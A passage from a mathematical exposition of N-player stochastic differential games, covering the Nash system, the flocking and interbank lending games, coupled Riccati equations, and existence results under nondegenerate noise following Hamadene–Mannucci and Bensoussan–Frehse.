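E[g^i(X′_T)] = u^i(t,x) + E[ ∫_t^T ( ∂_t u^i + ½ tr(s sᵀ D²u^i) + b(r, X′_r, β, a*^{-i})·∇u^i ) dr ].

By the Nash system, the first two terms of the integrand add up to −h^i at the equilibrium actions. The last term is h^i minus f^i at the actions after the deviation. Moving the running cost to the left-hand side gives

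J^i(β, a*^{-i}) = u^i(t,x) + E[ ∫_t^T ( h^i(β, a*^{-i}) − h^i(a*) ) dr ],

where J^i is the cost from (t,x), and both Hamiltonians use the gradient ∇u^i(r, X′_r). The Isaacs condition makes the integrand nonnegative, so the deviation cannot cost less than u^i(t,x). If β = a*^i, the integrand is zero and the cost is exactly u^i(t,x). This proves the theorem.

Lacker obtains the same result by applying the single-player theorem once for each player, with the other players' rules fixed. The calculation above also gives exactly how much a player loses by deviating. This calculation remains valid if β depends on the past, provided the state equation still has a solution.

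The theorem does not guarantee that the Nash system has a smooth solution. The main existence results concern nondegenerate noise.

### When each player controls a private state

The static game becomes trivial if player i's action affects only the drift of X^i and player i's own running cost. Write b^j(t, x, a^j) for the drift of X^j and p^i_j for the part of p^i that belongs to x^j. Then

h^i = b^i(t, x, a^i)·p^i_i + f^i(t, x, a^i) + Σ_{j≠i} b^j(t, x, a^j)·p^i_j.

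The last sum does not contain a^i, so player i can minimise the first two terms without knowing what the others do. The static game splits into N separate minimisations. Lacker concludes that the generalised Isaacs condition holds in these games, as long as each minimum is attained and the minimiser can be chosen measurably. This remains true if the drift of X^i depends on all the players' positions.

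The same separation can occur when the players share one state. After conversion to costs, one of Hamadene and Mannucci's examples has drift c(t,x) − a^1 − a^2 and action costs (a^1)² and 2(a^2)², with a^1 in [0, 1] and a^2 in [−1, 1]. The minimisers are p^1/2 and p^2/4, cut off at the ends of the intervals, and depend continuously on the gradients. In another example, actions have no cost and the drift is c(t,x) + a^1 + a^2. Player 1's minimiser jumps from one end of the interval to the other when p^1 changes sign. At p^1 = 0 player 1 is indifferent between all actions, but the choice still affects player 2, whose Hamiltonian contains p^2 a^1.

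A common model with private states has dX^i = a^i dt + dW^i, running cost ½|a^i|² + F^i(x) and terminal cost G^i(x). Write D_j for the gradient with respect to x^j and Δ_j for the sum of the second derivatives with respect to the components of x^j. The minimiser is a^i = −D_i u^i, and the Nash system becomes

∂_t u^i + ½ Σ_j Δ_j u^i − ½|D_i u^i|² − Σ_{j≠i} D_j u^j · D_j u^i + F^i(x) = 0, u^i(T,x) = G^i(x).

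The second derivatives come from the noise in every player's position. The term −½|D_i u^i|² is the minimum over a^i of a^i·D_i u^i + ½|a^i|², so it combines the benefit of player i's own movement with its cost. F^i is the running cost of the current positions.

The remaining sum couples the equations. Player j moves with velocity −D_j u^j, and D_j u^i measures how player i's remaining cost changes as player j moves. The product −D_j u^j · D_j u^i is the rate at which player j's movement changes player i's remaining cost. Both factors are unknown and can depend on all N positions. Cirant and colleagues give the general form, which covers other action costs by replacing D_j u^j with the derivative of player j's Hamiltonian.

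The coupling sum also contains the players' reactions to one another, which become visible after differentiation. For one-dimensional positions, let w^i = ∂_i u^i, so that player i's velocity is −w^i. Differentiating the i-th equation with respect to x^i gives

∂_t w^i + ½ Σ_j ∂_jj w^i − Σ_j w^j ∂_j w^i − Σ_{j≠i} (∂_i w^j)(∂_j u^i) + ∂_i F^i = 0.

The factor −∂_i w^j is the change in player j's velocity when player i's position changes, and ∂_j u^i is the effect of player j's position on player i's cost. Cirant and colleagues also write down a similar system for the open-loop equilibrium. For this model, it is the same equation without the last sum over j ≠ i, because under open-loop strategies no player reacts to another's deviation.

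### The flocking game

In the flocking game, each player wants to finish near the average position and pays for effort. Lacker solves it in his lecture notes as an N-player version of steering towards a fixed target. The dynamics and costs are

dX^i_t = a^i_t dt + dW^i_t, J^i = E[ ½ ∫_0^T (a^i_t)² dt + (λ/2)(X̄_T − X^i_T)² ],

where X̄ is the mean of X^1, ..., X^N and λ > 0. The positions are one-dimensional and there are at least two players. Here F^i = 0 and G^i(x) = (λ/2)(x̄ − x^i)².

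The terminal cost is quadratic in the player's distance from the mean, which suggests trying

u^i(t,x) = ½ p(t)(x̄ − x^i)² + q(t)

with the same functions p and q for every player. When player i moves by a small amount, the mean moves by 1/N of that amount, so the derivatives are

∂_i u^i = −(1 − 1/N) p (x̄ − x^i), and ∂_j u^i = (1/N) p (x̄ − x^i) for j ≠ i.

The second derivatives add up to (1 − 1/N)p. The player's own control term is −½(1 − 1/N)² p² (x̄ − x^i)². The coupling term is

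−Σ_{j≠i} ∂_j u^j ∂_j u^i = (1/N)(1 − 1/N) p² (x̄ − x^i) Σ_{j≠i} (x̄ − x^j).

The distances x̄ − x^j sum to zero over all N players, so the last sum equals −(x̄ − x^i), and the coupling term is −(1/N)(1 − 1/N) p² (x̄ − x^i)². This term has the same form as the others, so the quadratic guess works.

Collecting the terms with and without (x̄ − x^i)² gives two ordinary differential equations:

p′ = (1 − 1/N²) p², p(T) = λ,

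q′ = −½(1 − 1/N) p, q(T) = 0.

Their solutions are

p(t) = 1 / (1/λ + (1 − 1/N²)(T − t)),

q(t) = ½ · N/(N+1) · log(1 + λ(1 − 1/N²)(T − t)).

Since a^i = −∂_i u^i, the equilibrium rule is

a^i(t,x) = (1 − 1/N)(x̄ − x^i) / (1/λ + (1 − 1/N²)(T − t)).

The value functions are smooth and the rules are linear, so the verification theorem applies. If a player uses β instead of a*^i, the formula for the resulting loss simplifies to ½ E[ ∫_0^T (β_t − a*^i(t, X′_t))² dt ].

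Lacker's notes misprint the additive term q, with 1 − 1/N² in place of N/(N+1) and the wrong sign for their convention of maximising rewards. The formula above agrees with the one that Carmona, Fouque and Sun derive for a more general game in *Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk* (2013).

### The open-loop equilibrium of the same game

Suppose player i changes a^i to a^i + εη, where η is an adapted process, while the other players' action processes stay fixed. This changes X̄_T − X^i_T by −(1 − 1/N) ε ∫_0^T η_t dt. At an optimum, the derivative of the cost with respect to ε is zero, so

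E[ ∫_0^T η_t ( a^i_t − λ(1 − 1/N)(X̄_T − X^i_T) ) dt ] = 0

for every such η. Since η_t can depend only on what has happened up to time t, the condition is equivalent to

a^i_t = λ(1 − 1/N) E_t[ X̄_T − X^i_T ],

where E_t is the expectation given the noise up to time t. The cost is convex in a^i, so this condition is also sufficient for a best response.

The right-hand side is a forecast of one fixed random quantity. Today's best forecast of a later forecast is today's forecast, so E_t[a^i_r] = a^i_t for every r after t. The actions of all the players also add up to zero, so they do not move the mean. Therefore

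E_t[ X̄_T − X^i_T ] = X̄_t − X^i_t − (T − t) a^i_t.

Substituting this into the condition and solving for a^i_t gives

a^i_t = (1 − 1/N)(X̄_t − X^i_t) / (1/λ + (1 − 1/N)(T − t)).

The formula differs from the feedback rule only in its denominator, which has 1 − 1/N instead of 1 − 1/N². The equilibrium is still open-loop, although the formula uses the current state.

The table gives the coefficient of (X̄ − X^i) at time 0 for λ = T = 1.

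| Number of players | Open-loop | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.286 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 0.452 |
| 100 | 0.4975 | 0.4950 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Why players do less under feedback

Suppose player i is below the mean and makes less effort to catch up. The mean is then lower than it would have been. If the others use feedback rules, they respond by moving down, towards player i. This closes part of the distance without any effort from player i, so effort is worth less, and the same holds for every player. If the others follow open-loop plans, they don't respond, so holding back brings no such help.

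The size of this effect follows from the reaction term in the differentiated equation. A change in player i's position changes the velocity of each of the N − 1 other players by an amount proportional to 1/N, and each of their positions affects player i's cost by an amount proportional to 1/N. The reactions therefore add (N − 1)/N² to the coefficient in the equation for p, which raises it from 1 − 1/N to 1 − 1/N². For λ = T = 1 and large N, the open-loop coefficient in the table is about 1/(4N) below its limit, and the feedback coefficient is about 1/(2N) below.

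Suppose there are two players, and player 2 uses the open-loop formula as a feedback rule. Player 1's best response then has coefficient 0.277 at time 0, not the 0.333 given by the formula. Player 1 would gain by deviating, so the formula is not a feedback equilibrium when both players use it as a rule.

In both equilibria, the players exert less effort than they would if they cooperated. If they minimised the sum of their costs, the coefficient at time 0 would be 0.5 for every N, because they would consider that moving towards the mean also helps the others. For two players who start at the same point, with λ = T = 1, the expected cost per player is 0.173 under cooperation, 0.185 in the open-loop equilibrium and 0.187 in the feedback equilibrium, so being able to react to each other makes both players slightly worse off in this case.

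Carmona and colleagues study a version of this game for banks. X^i is the logarithm of bank i's reserves, and a^i is the rate at which it borrows from a central bank. The banks also lend to one another, which adds the drift κ(X̄ − X^i), and the running cost is

½(a^i)² − θ a^i (x̄ − x^i) + (γ/2)(x̄ − x^i)², with θ² ≤ γ.

The constant θ sets the incentive to borrow or lend, and γ penalises reserves that differ from the average. The feedback equilibrium satisfies

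p′ = 2(κ + θ) p + (1 − 1/N²) p² − (γ − θ²),

and the open-loop equation again has 1 − 1/N in place of 1 − 1/N². Setting κ, θ and γ to zero gives the flocking game. According to *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory* (2020), the banking game has exactly one equilibrium of each kind for every N, and the two converge to the same limit as N grows. Carmona and colleagues find that the banks borrow and lend at a higher rate in the open-loop equilibrium.

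The banks' actions sum to zero in both equilibria, so they do not affect the average reserves. The banks stay closer together, but the average still moves randomly. With ten banks, independent noise of unit strength, T = 1 and a default level 0.7 below the starting point, the probability that the average reaches the default level is about 3%, compared with about one half for a single bank on its own. Default of the average is therefore rare, but when it happens, banks that keep close to the average tend to default together.

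### Linear-quadratic games and Riccati equations

The quadratic guess works for every linear-quadratic game, at least formally. Let

dX_t = (A X_t + Σ_j B_j a^j_t) dt + s dW_t,

with a constant matrix s, and let player i minimise

½ E[ ∫_0^T ( XᵀQ^i X + (a^i)ᵀR^i a^i ) dt + X_TᵀG^i X_T ],

where R^i is positive definite. Try u^i(t,x) = ½ xᵀP^i(t)x + q^i(t), with P^i a symmetric matrix. The static game gives a^i = −(R^i)^{−1} B_iᵀ P^i x. Writing S_j = B_j (R^j)^{−1} B_jᵀ and matching the quadratic terms leads to

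(P^i)′ + AᵀP^i + P^i A + Q^i − P^i S_i P^i − Σ_{j≠i} (P^i S_j P^j + P^j S_j P^i) = 0, P^i(T) = G^i.

These are coupled Riccati equations, ordinary differential equations in which the unknowns appear quadratically. The sum over j ≠ i is the matrix form of the coupling sum in the Nash system. Once the P^i are known, integrating (q^i)′ = −½ tr(s sᵀ P^i) gives the additive terms q^i.

The reduction replaces N partial differential equations in n space variables with N n(n+1)/2 ordinary differential equations. If each player has a one-dimensional private state, then n = N, which gives 550 equations for ten players and 505,000 for a hundred. The number of equations grows like N³, far more slowly than the number of points in an N-dimensional grid, which grows exponentially with N.

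Sun and Yong prove that, for two players, a closed-loop equilibrium exists if and only if the coupled symmetric Riccati equations have a solution that satisfies certain side conditions. Their theorem allows the noise to depend on the state and the actions. Open-loop equilibria that can be written as functions of the state lead to a different set of Riccati equations, whose solutions are generally not symmetric.

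One of their examples has two players who both push the same state towards zero, with dX = (a^1 + a^2) dt + X dW and costs E[X_T² + ∫_0^T (a^i_t)² dt]. Write τ = T − t for the remaining time. Each player's action is −X times

e^τ/(2e^τ − 1) in the open-loop equilibrium, and e^τ/(3e^τ − 2) in the closed-loop equilibrium.

At τ = 1 these coefficients are 0.613 and 0.442. The difference is larger than in the two-player flocking game because both players control the same state, so each can rely more on the other's control.

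The Riccati equations do not always have a solution on all of [0, T]. Suppose λ is negative in the flocking game, so that the players want to end up far from the mean. The formula for p then becomes infinite when (1 − 1/N²)(T − t) = 1/|λ|. With N = 2 and λ = −1, this happens at a remaining time of 4/3, so the quadratic guess gives no equilibrium for longer games. Sun and Yong note a lack of good general conditions for solvability. Cirant and Redaelli (2024), in *Some remarks on linear-quadratic closed-loop games with many players*, identify structural assumptions that give solvability with good control as N increases. They treat players on a sparse network and large groups with many interactions that need not be symmetric.

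Even when the Riccati equations have a solution, it seldom has an explicit formula. Lacker and Soret (2020), in *A case study on stochastic games on large graphs*, find a nearly explicit one for a flocking game on a network. Each player wants to finish near the average of their direct neighbours, with terminal cost (λ/2)(X^i_T − neighbours' average)². The network must look the same from every player's position, as a ring does. Let M be the matrix that replaces each player's position by the average of the neighbours' positions, and let L = M − I. The equilibrium actions are

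a(t,x) = f′(τ) L (I − f(τ)L)^{−1} x,

where f solves f′ = λQ′(f) with f(0) = 0, and Q(y) is the N-th root of det(I − yL). So one scalar equation replaces the N matrix equations.

The inverse matrix makes each player's action depend on players who are not direct neighbours. It can be expanded as

(I − fL)^{−1} = (1/(1+f)) · ( I + (f/(1+f)) M + (f/(1+f))² M² + ... ),

and each further power of M brings in players one step further away. Take four players in a ring, with λ = T = 1. At time 0, each player gives weight of about 0.14 to the position of each neighbour and 0.07 to that of the player opposite, who does not appear in their cost at all. The opposite player matters because the neighbours will move towards that player too. As the end approaches, f tends to zero and only the neighbours matter.

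Explicit solutions like these depend on the exact form of the game. Carmona and colleagues observe that adding a term that is nonlinear in the average to the dynamics or the costs makes computing an exact equilibrium "hopeless". The value functions are then generally no longer quadratic, and one has to work with the full Nash system.

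## Existence and uniqueness when noise acts in every direction

Outside the linear-quadratic case, the value functions rarely have an explicit formula, so one must prove that the Nash system has a solution. The main theorems assume nondegenerate noise: the matrix s(t,x) is invertible, s and its inverse are bounded, and s is Lipschitz in x.

### Why Nash's fixed-point argument does not carry over

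John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. He mapped each profile of strategies to the set of best replies to it. An equilibrium is a profile that belongs to its own set of best replies. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if the strategies form a compact convex set, the best replies to each profile form a nonempty convex set, and limits of best replies are best replies to the limiting profile.

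The set of feedback rules is convex but infinite-dimensional, and bounded sets of functions are usually not compact. For example, let r_k(x) be the sign of sin(kx), which is a rule on the real line with values in [−1, 1]. As k grows, r_k switches between −1 and 1 more often, and no subsequence converges pointwise. Requiring only that the averages over every bounded region converge restores compactness, and in this weak sense r_k tends to the rule 0. But the costs are then no longer continuous. A running cost of a² is 1 under every r_k and 0 under the limit rule. The drift can also be discontinuous. If it is a^1 a^2 and both players use r_k, it is 1 for every k, but it is 0 if both use the limit rule.

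The set of best replies may also fail to be convex. Suppose a player chooses a in [−1, 1], has running cost −a² and has no influence on the state. Every rule with values −1 and 1 is optimal, but the average of two such rules can be 0, which is the worst choice. Best replies can jump too. If the Hamiltonian is linear in the player's action, the best action is at one end of an interval or the other, depending on the sign of the action's coefficient. A tiny change in an opponent's rule can reverse that sign over a whole region.

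Randomising makes the set of best replies convex again. Hamadene and Mannucci note that Borkar and Ghosh used this approach in 1992. Randomising does not solve the problem with the drift a^1 a^2, because the two players' switches are coordinated, and taking the limit of each player's rule separately loses that coordination.

### A fixed point among the value functions

Value functions are much smoother than feedback rules, and the theory of parabolic equations gives their exact degree of smoothness. One therefore looks for a fixed point among the value functions, then derives the feedback rules from it.

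Hamadene and Mannucci carry this out for two players, and the argument is the same for N players. In the first of their three cases, b, f^i and g^i are bounded and continuous, and the static game's equilibrium α, which exists by the generalised Isaacs condition, depends continuously on the gradients. They conclude that the Nash system has a bounded solution on the whole of [0,T] × R^n and that the corresponding rules form an equilibrium. Friedman had proved such a result for games that end when the state leaves a bounded region.

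The proof starts with a game of Friedman's kind, which stops when the state leaves the ball |x| < R. Choose any functions w^1, ..., w^N with continuous gradients and insert these gradients into α. This freezes everybody's actions at

ā^i(t,x) = α^i(t, x, ∇w^1(t,x), ..., ∇w^N(t,x)).

Now solve, for each i separately,

∂_t u^i + ½ tr(s sᵀ D²u^i) + b(t,x,ā)·∇u^i + f^i(t,x,ā) = 0,

with u^i = g^i at time T and on the boundary of the ball. These equations are linear and no longer coupled. The solution u^i is player i's expected cost when everyone uses ā. If it turns out that u^i = w^i for every i, the functions solve the Nash system.

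Since u^i is an expected cost over a period of at most T,

|u^i| ≤ T sup|f^i| + sup|g^i|.

This bound depends neither on the choice of w nor on R.

The gradients also have a bound that does not depend on w, because noise smooths. Suppose s is the identity matrix and the state ranges over all of R^n. Averaging a bounded function φ over the position of a Brownian motion after time r gives a function whose gradient is at most √(2/(πr)) sup|φ|, even if φ itself is discontinuous. This blows up as r → 0, but slowly enough to have a finite integral. Let M and B be bounds for |f^i| and |b|, let L be the Lipschitz constant of g^i, and let G(τ) be the largest value of |∇u^i| when time τ remains. Then

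G(τ) ≤ L + √(2/π) ∫_0^τ (τ − r)^{−1/2} (M + B G(r)) dr.

An inequality of this form bounds G on [0,T]. For example, if B = 0 and T = 1, the gradient is at most L + 1.6 M, no matter how irregular the frozen actions are.

On a ball, and for general s, if g^i is sufficiently smooth, the classical theory of linear parabolic equations also bounds the integrals of |∂_t u^i|^q and |D²u^i|^q for every finite q. If q > n + 2, a Sobolev embedding theorem then gives a Hölder bound on the gradient, meaning that ∇u^i changes between two points by at most a constant times their distance to the power 1 − (n+2)/q.

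The functions w whose values and gradients satisfy these bounds form a convex set. This set is compact because, by the Ascoli-Arzelà theorem, every sequence in it has a subsequence along which the functions and their gradients converge uniformly. The map from w to u sends the set into itself. It is continuous because if the gradients of w change little, so do the actions ā, the coefficients of the linear equations, and their solutions. Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to infinitely many dimensions, then gives a w with u = w.

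Hamadene and Mannucci present this step as an iteration in which the gradients from one round determine the actions in the next. Compactness gives a convergent subsequence of rounds, but the rounds immediately before those in the subsequence could converge to a different limit, for example if the iteration cycles. Schauder's theorem avoids this problem by giving a fixed point without requiring the iteration to converge.

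Letting R tend to infinity gives a solution on the whole space. On a fixed ball of radius R_0, the solutions for all larger R satisfy the same bounds, because the bound on |u^i| does not depend on R and the derivative estimates are local. We can therefore choose a subsequence that converges on the ball of radius 1, a further subsequence of it that converges on the ball of radius 2, and so on. The diagonal sequence, whose kth member is the kth member of the kth subsequence, converges on every ball, and its limit solves the Nash system on R^n.

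The verification theorem needs a small change because the usual Itô formula requires continuous second derivatives. The solution has a continuous gradient, but its second derivatives may exist only almost everywhere. The Itô-Krylov formula covers this case. One approximates u^i by smooth functions, applies the ordinary formula to them, and shows that the error vanishes. This step also uses the nondegenerate noise, which gives the state a probability density with Gaussian bounds. The state therefore spends no time in the set of measure zero where the equation may fail. Without noise, it could stay in such a set for the whole game. If the coefficients and α are also Hölder continuous, the second derivatives are continuous and the original theorem applies.

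### Actions that jump between extremes

Continuity of α in the gradients is a strong assumption when actions are bounded and costs are linear in them. Mannucci (2004), in *Nonzero-sum stochastic differential games with discontinuous feedback*, removed it for a two-player game in a bounded region. After conversion to costs, the drift is b_1(x)a^1 + b_2(x)a^2, player i's running cost is l_i(x)a^i, and both actions lie in [0, 1]. Write

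m^i = b_i·∇u^i + l_i.

Player i chooses a^i = 1 where m^i < 0, chooses a^i = 0 where m^i > 0, and is indifferent where m^i = 0. Engineers call such a rule bang-bang.

Mannucci replaces the jump by a smooth function that falls from 1 to 0 over an interval of length 1/k. Classical theory gives a solution of the smoothed system, and all the bounds are independent of k because the smoothed actions still lie in [0, 1]. Along a subsequence, the value functions and their gradients converge uniformly, but the actions converge only weakly, in the sense of averages, to functions h^1 and h^2. Each h^i equals 0 or 1 where m^i ≠ 0, as required, but can take any value between 0 and 1 where m^i = 0.

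Weak convergence is enough here because each action appears in the equations multiplied only by gradients, which converge uniformly. If the drift contained a product of two players' actions, such as a^1 a^2, the weak limit of the product may differ from the product of the weak limits. This is why the drift is assumed to be a sum of the players' separate contributions.

The values of h^i at points of indifference matter, because player 1's action also appears in player 2's equation. One cannot fix them in advance, say at 0, since the set where m^1 = 0 may have positive volume. Mannucci points this out, but then states the theorem on equilibria for every choice of actions at such points, which is too broad. Suppose dX = (a^1 + a^2) dt + dW with actions in [−1, 1], player 1 has no costs, and player 2 minimises E[X_T²]. One solution of the system has u^1 = 0 and h^1 = 0, and player 2 then uses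 −sign(x). Player 1 is indifferent everywhere, so under the theorem as worded, a^1 = 1 with the same rule for player 2 would also be an equilibrium. But if player 1 always plays 1, player 2 does better by pushing down even when the state is slightly below zero. The equilibrium consists of the actions h^1 and h^2 that appear in the limiting equations.

In their second case, Hamadene and Mannucci extend the result to the whole space. If the state is one-dimensional, the drift can be any smooth, bounded sum of one term per player, as long as each player's set of best actions is always convex. In higher dimensions, they require the drift to be linear in the actions.

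Their third case allows the drift to grow linearly in x and the terminal costs to grow like |x|^β. The bound T sup|f^i| + sup|g^i| is then infinite. Its replacement is

|u^i(t,x)| ≤ C(1 + |x|^β),

which holds because a drift of linear growth, whatever the players do, keeps the expected value of |X_T|^β below a constant times 1 + |x|^β. On any fixed ball the value functions are therefore still bounded, and the local estimates work as before. Some limit on growth is unavoidable. If g(x) = exp(γx²) and the state is a Brownian motion started at 0, the expected terminal cost is 1/√(1 − 2γT), which is infinite from T = 1/(2γ) on. Addona, Angiuli and colleagues (2015), in *On coupled systems of Kolmogorov equations with applications to stochastic differential games*, also let the volatility grow with x.

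### No comparison principle for systems

A single HJB equation has a comparison principle, which means that raising the terminal cost g never lowers the solution u. This holds because, at a point where the difference between two solutions is largest, their gradients agree, and so do their Hamiltonians. Only the second derivatives differ, and the sign of that difference is known.

In a system, where the difference between two solutions' u^1 components is largest, the gradients of those components agree, but the gradients of the u^2 components generally do not, and the first equation contains both gradients. Suppose only player 2 can act, with dX = a^2 dt + dW and a^2 in [−1, 1], and player 1's terminal cost is x. If player 2's terminal cost is −1 − tanh x, player 2 always moves right and u^1 = x + (T − t). If player 2's terminal cost is instead 1 + tanh x, which is higher everywhere, player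 2 always moves left and u^1 = x − (T − t). Neither player's terminal cost has decreased anywhere, but player 1's value function is lower at every time before T.

The standard proofs of existence and uniqueness for viscosity solutions rely on the comparison principle. The definition of a viscosity solution u applies to one equation at a time and involves touching the graph of u with smooth functions from above and below. In a game, the equation for u^1 also contains ∇u^2, which may not exist at the point of contact. The players' actions in the static game depend on the gradients, so a nonsmooth solution does not determine them. Two-player zero-sum games avoid the problem because they reduce to one equation. Jackson (2022), in *On quasilinear parabolic systems and FBSDEs of quadratic growth*, lists the failure of comparison among the main difficulties of systems.

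### Quadratic costs and quadratic gradients

The existence proof above used the bound on the drift. With unbounded actions and quadratic effort costs, players choose actions proportional to the gradients, so the Nash system contains terms such as |D_i u^i|² and D_j u^j · D_j u^i.

Quadratic growth is the borderline case, which one can see by magnifying the solution near a point. Let v(t,x) = u(ε²t, εx), and suppose u solves ∂_t u + ½Δu + |∇u|^γ = 0, where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives. Then

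∂_t v + ½Δv + ε^{2−γ} |∇v|^γ = 0.

If γ < 2, the nonlinear term vanishes as ε tends to zero, so the noise's smoothing dominates at small scales. Jackson cites a classical theorem that gives smooth solutions of systems on bounded domains when the growth is strictly below quadratic. If γ = 2, the nonlinear term is equally strong at every scale.

For one equation this does no harm. The equation ∂_t u + ½Δu − ½|∇u|² = 0 becomes the heat equation for e^{−u}, and more general quadratic equations yield to similar substitutions. Systems can behave quite differently. The standard case is the harmonic map heat flow, in which u(t,x) is a vector of length 1 that evolves forwards in time by

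∂_t u = Δu + |∇u|² u.

Each component stays between −1 and 1 for as long as the solution exists. But Kung-Ching Chang, Weiyue Ding and Rugang Ye proved in 1992 that for some smooth initial maps from a disc to the sphere, the gradient becomes infinite in finite time, as the map wraps around the sphere inside a smaller and smaller disc. In three dimensions, even the time-independent equation has the bounded solution u = x/|x|, which is discontinuous at the origin. Bensoussan and Frehse (1990), in *Cα-regularity results for quasilinear parabolic systems*, cite a counterexample by Struwe in which a solution loses regularity after some time.

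The harmonic map flow example rules out any proof that uses only the quadratic growth and a bound on u. It does not produce a game without a smooth equilibrium, because the flow is not the Nash system of a standard game.

### The conditions of Bensoussan and Frehse

Alain Bensoussan and Jens Frehse looked for the additional structure that prevents such singularities. They began in *Nonlinear elliptic systems in stochastic game theory* (1984) with games that have no fixed final time and whose value functions do not depend on t. *Smooth solutions of systems of quasilinear parabolic equations* (2002) treats the time-dependent case.

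Write H^i(t,x,p) for the Hamiltonian of player i at the static equilibrium, where p = (p^1, ..., p^N) lists all the gradients. The form of the condition in Bensoussan and Frehse's *On Bellman systems without zero order term* (2001) is

H^i = Q(x,p)·p^i + H_0^i(x,p), with |Q| ≤ C(1 + |p|) and |H_0^i| ≤ C(1 + |p^1|² + ... + |p^i|²).

It is enough that this holds for some numbering of the players, or more generally after replacing u^1, ..., u^N by suitable linear combinations.

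The first term is natural in a game. All the players share one state, so each player's Hamiltonian contains the same drift b multiplied by that player's own gradient, and one can take Q = b. The restrictive part of the condition concerns the running costs. At the equilibrium actions, player 1's running cost may grow quadratically only in p^1, player 2's only in p^1 and p^2, and so on. If the drift is a sum of the actions and player i's running cost is ½|a^i|² plus a bounded function of the state, then a^i = −p^i, the running cost becomes ½|p^i|² plus a bounded term, and the condition holds. It holds for the same reason in the common model in which each player has a private state.

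Jackson (2021), in *Global existence for quadratic FBSDE systems and application to stochastic differential games*, obtains feedback equilibria on the whole space from a slightly weaker condition,

|H^i| ≤ C(1 + |p^i||p| + Σ_{j<i} |p^j|² + κ(|p|)),

where κ grows more slowly than quadratically. This theorem covers games in which each player adds a separate term to the drift and no player's action enters another's running cost, under technical conditions on the data. The costs must be bounded apart from the cost of effort, so linear-quadratic games are generally not covered. Some restriction is necessary: the flocking game in which players want to end far apart has quadratic value functions that become infinite at a finite remaining time.

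The proof has three stages, each of which uses the one before. The first stage bounds the u^i. In the common model, player i's effort cost is never negative, so u^i ≥ −(T sup|F^i| + sup|G^i|). Player i could also make no effort, so u^i ≤ T sup|F^i| + sup|G^i|.

The structure is needed for the next stage, a Hölder bound on u. Jackson's 2022 proof establishes this bound one player at a time, in order. It first shows that u^1 is Hölder continuous, then uses this to control the |p^1|² terms in the second equation and deduce that u^2 is Hölder continuous, and so on.

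A gradient bound then follows. Over a ball of radius ε, a Hölder continuous function changes by at most a constant times ε^α. Magnifying the ball to radius 1 and dividing the function, after subtracting a constant, by ε^α gives a new equation. Its quadratic term has a factor of ε^α and is small, so smoothing dominates again. Once the gradients are bounded, one can change the Hamiltonians for gradients above the bound without affecting the solution. The altered system has only linear growth, so the earlier existence proof applies.

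### When one player's action enters another's cost

Let two players control a state in R^n by dX = (a^1 + a^2) dt + dW, with running costs

½|a^i|² + θ a^1·a^2 + F^i(x)

and −1 < θ < 1. Minimising the Hamiltonians gives a^1 + θa^2 = −p^1 and a^2 + θa^1 = −p^2, so

a^1 = (θp^2 − p^1)/(1 − θ²), a^2 = (θp^1 − p^2)/(1 − θ²).

Player 1's Hamiltonian now contains −½θ²|p^2|²/(1 − θ²)², and player 2's contains the same expression with p^1 in place of p^2. If θ ≠ 0, neither numbering of the players satisfies the condition.

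The linear change of unknowns rescues this game. Put w = u^1 − u^2 and v = u^1 + u^2. The term θ a^1·a^2 cancels when one subtracts the two equations, which leaves

∂_t w + ½Δw − [(1 − 2θ)/(2(1 − θ²))] ∇w·∇v + F^1 − F^2 = 0.

The quadratic term is a multiple of ∇w, so the equation for w can come first. The equation for v comes second and may contain squares of both gradients.

One still needs bounds on u^1 and u^2. Let K be the larger of the values T sup|F^i| + sup|G^i| for i = 1, 2. Player i can choose a^i = 0, which removes both the effort and the coupling term, so u^i ≤ K. Adding the two players' costs gives a lower bound. If |θ| ≤ ½, the sum ½|a^1|² + ½|a^2|² + 2θ a^1·a^2 is never negative, so u^1 + u^2 ≥ −2K. Together, the two bounds give u^i ≥ −3K. Bensoussan and Frehse's 2001 paper also combines an upper bound for each player with a lower bound for the sum. Jackson generalises this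 to upper bounds for any finite collection of weighted sums of the value functions, provided the vectors of weights positively span R^N.

The 2001 paper applies this method to risk-averse players who minimise (1/δ) log E[exp(δ · cost)], with δ > 0, until the state leaves a bounded region. Risk aversion adds (δ/2)|p^i|² to player i's Hamiltonian, which is compatible with the structural condition, but u^i is harder to bound. For a Brownian motion started at the centre of [−1, 1] with exit time τ, E[exp(cτ)] is finite only if c < π²/8 ≈ 1.23. Bensoussan and Frehse therefore require certain constants to be small. The requirement is weaker if the drift has a large positive divergence, which tends to spread the state towards the boundary.

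Less is known about unequal coupling constants, θ_1 in player 1's cost and θ_2 in player 2's. If θ_1 = 0, then a^1 = −p^1, player 1's Hamiltonian is a multiple of p^1 and the condition holds for every θ_2. In *Diagonal elliptic Bellman systems to stochastic differential games with discount control*, Bensoussan and Frehse (2009) study the variant in which the players' actions also raise the rate at which future costs are discounted. They cover θ_1 = 0 but leave open whether their theorem applies to all pairs. Controlled discounting adds a term −u^i F(∇u), where F ≥ 0 grows quadratically. The sign is favourable, since with the opposite sign and F = |∇u|² this would be the term that makes harmonic maps singular.

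*Stochastic games for N players* (Bensoussan and Frehse, 2000) says that the structure of games fits "perfectly" with what the regularity proof requires. This is fair for games in which the only actions that enter a player's cost function are that player's own. Bensoussan and Frehse are more cautious about other games in *Nash and Stackelberg differential games* (2012), written with Vogelgesang, which calls the restrictions of the 2002 theory serious and notes that its own applications violate them.

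### The limit of two state dimensions

The 2012 paper replaces the restriction on the Hamiltonians with a limit of two dimensions on the common state. If each player has a private position on a line, the result covers two players but not three. The actions must enter the drift linearly and the costs quadratically, separately from the state. Under otherwise general conditions, feedback equilibria exist, also in Stackelberg games, where some players commit before others.

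The 2009 paper shows where such a limit comes from. Bensoussan and Frehse first bound the energy, the integral of |∇u|² over the region, and then prove the stronger estimate

∫ |∇u|² |log|x − x_0||^θ dx ≤ K

for every point x_0, with 0 < θ < 1 (here just an exponent). In a small ball of radius r around x_0, the logarithmic factor is at least |log r|^θ. The energy in the ball is therefore at most K/|log r|^θ, which tends to zero with r at the same rate everywhere.

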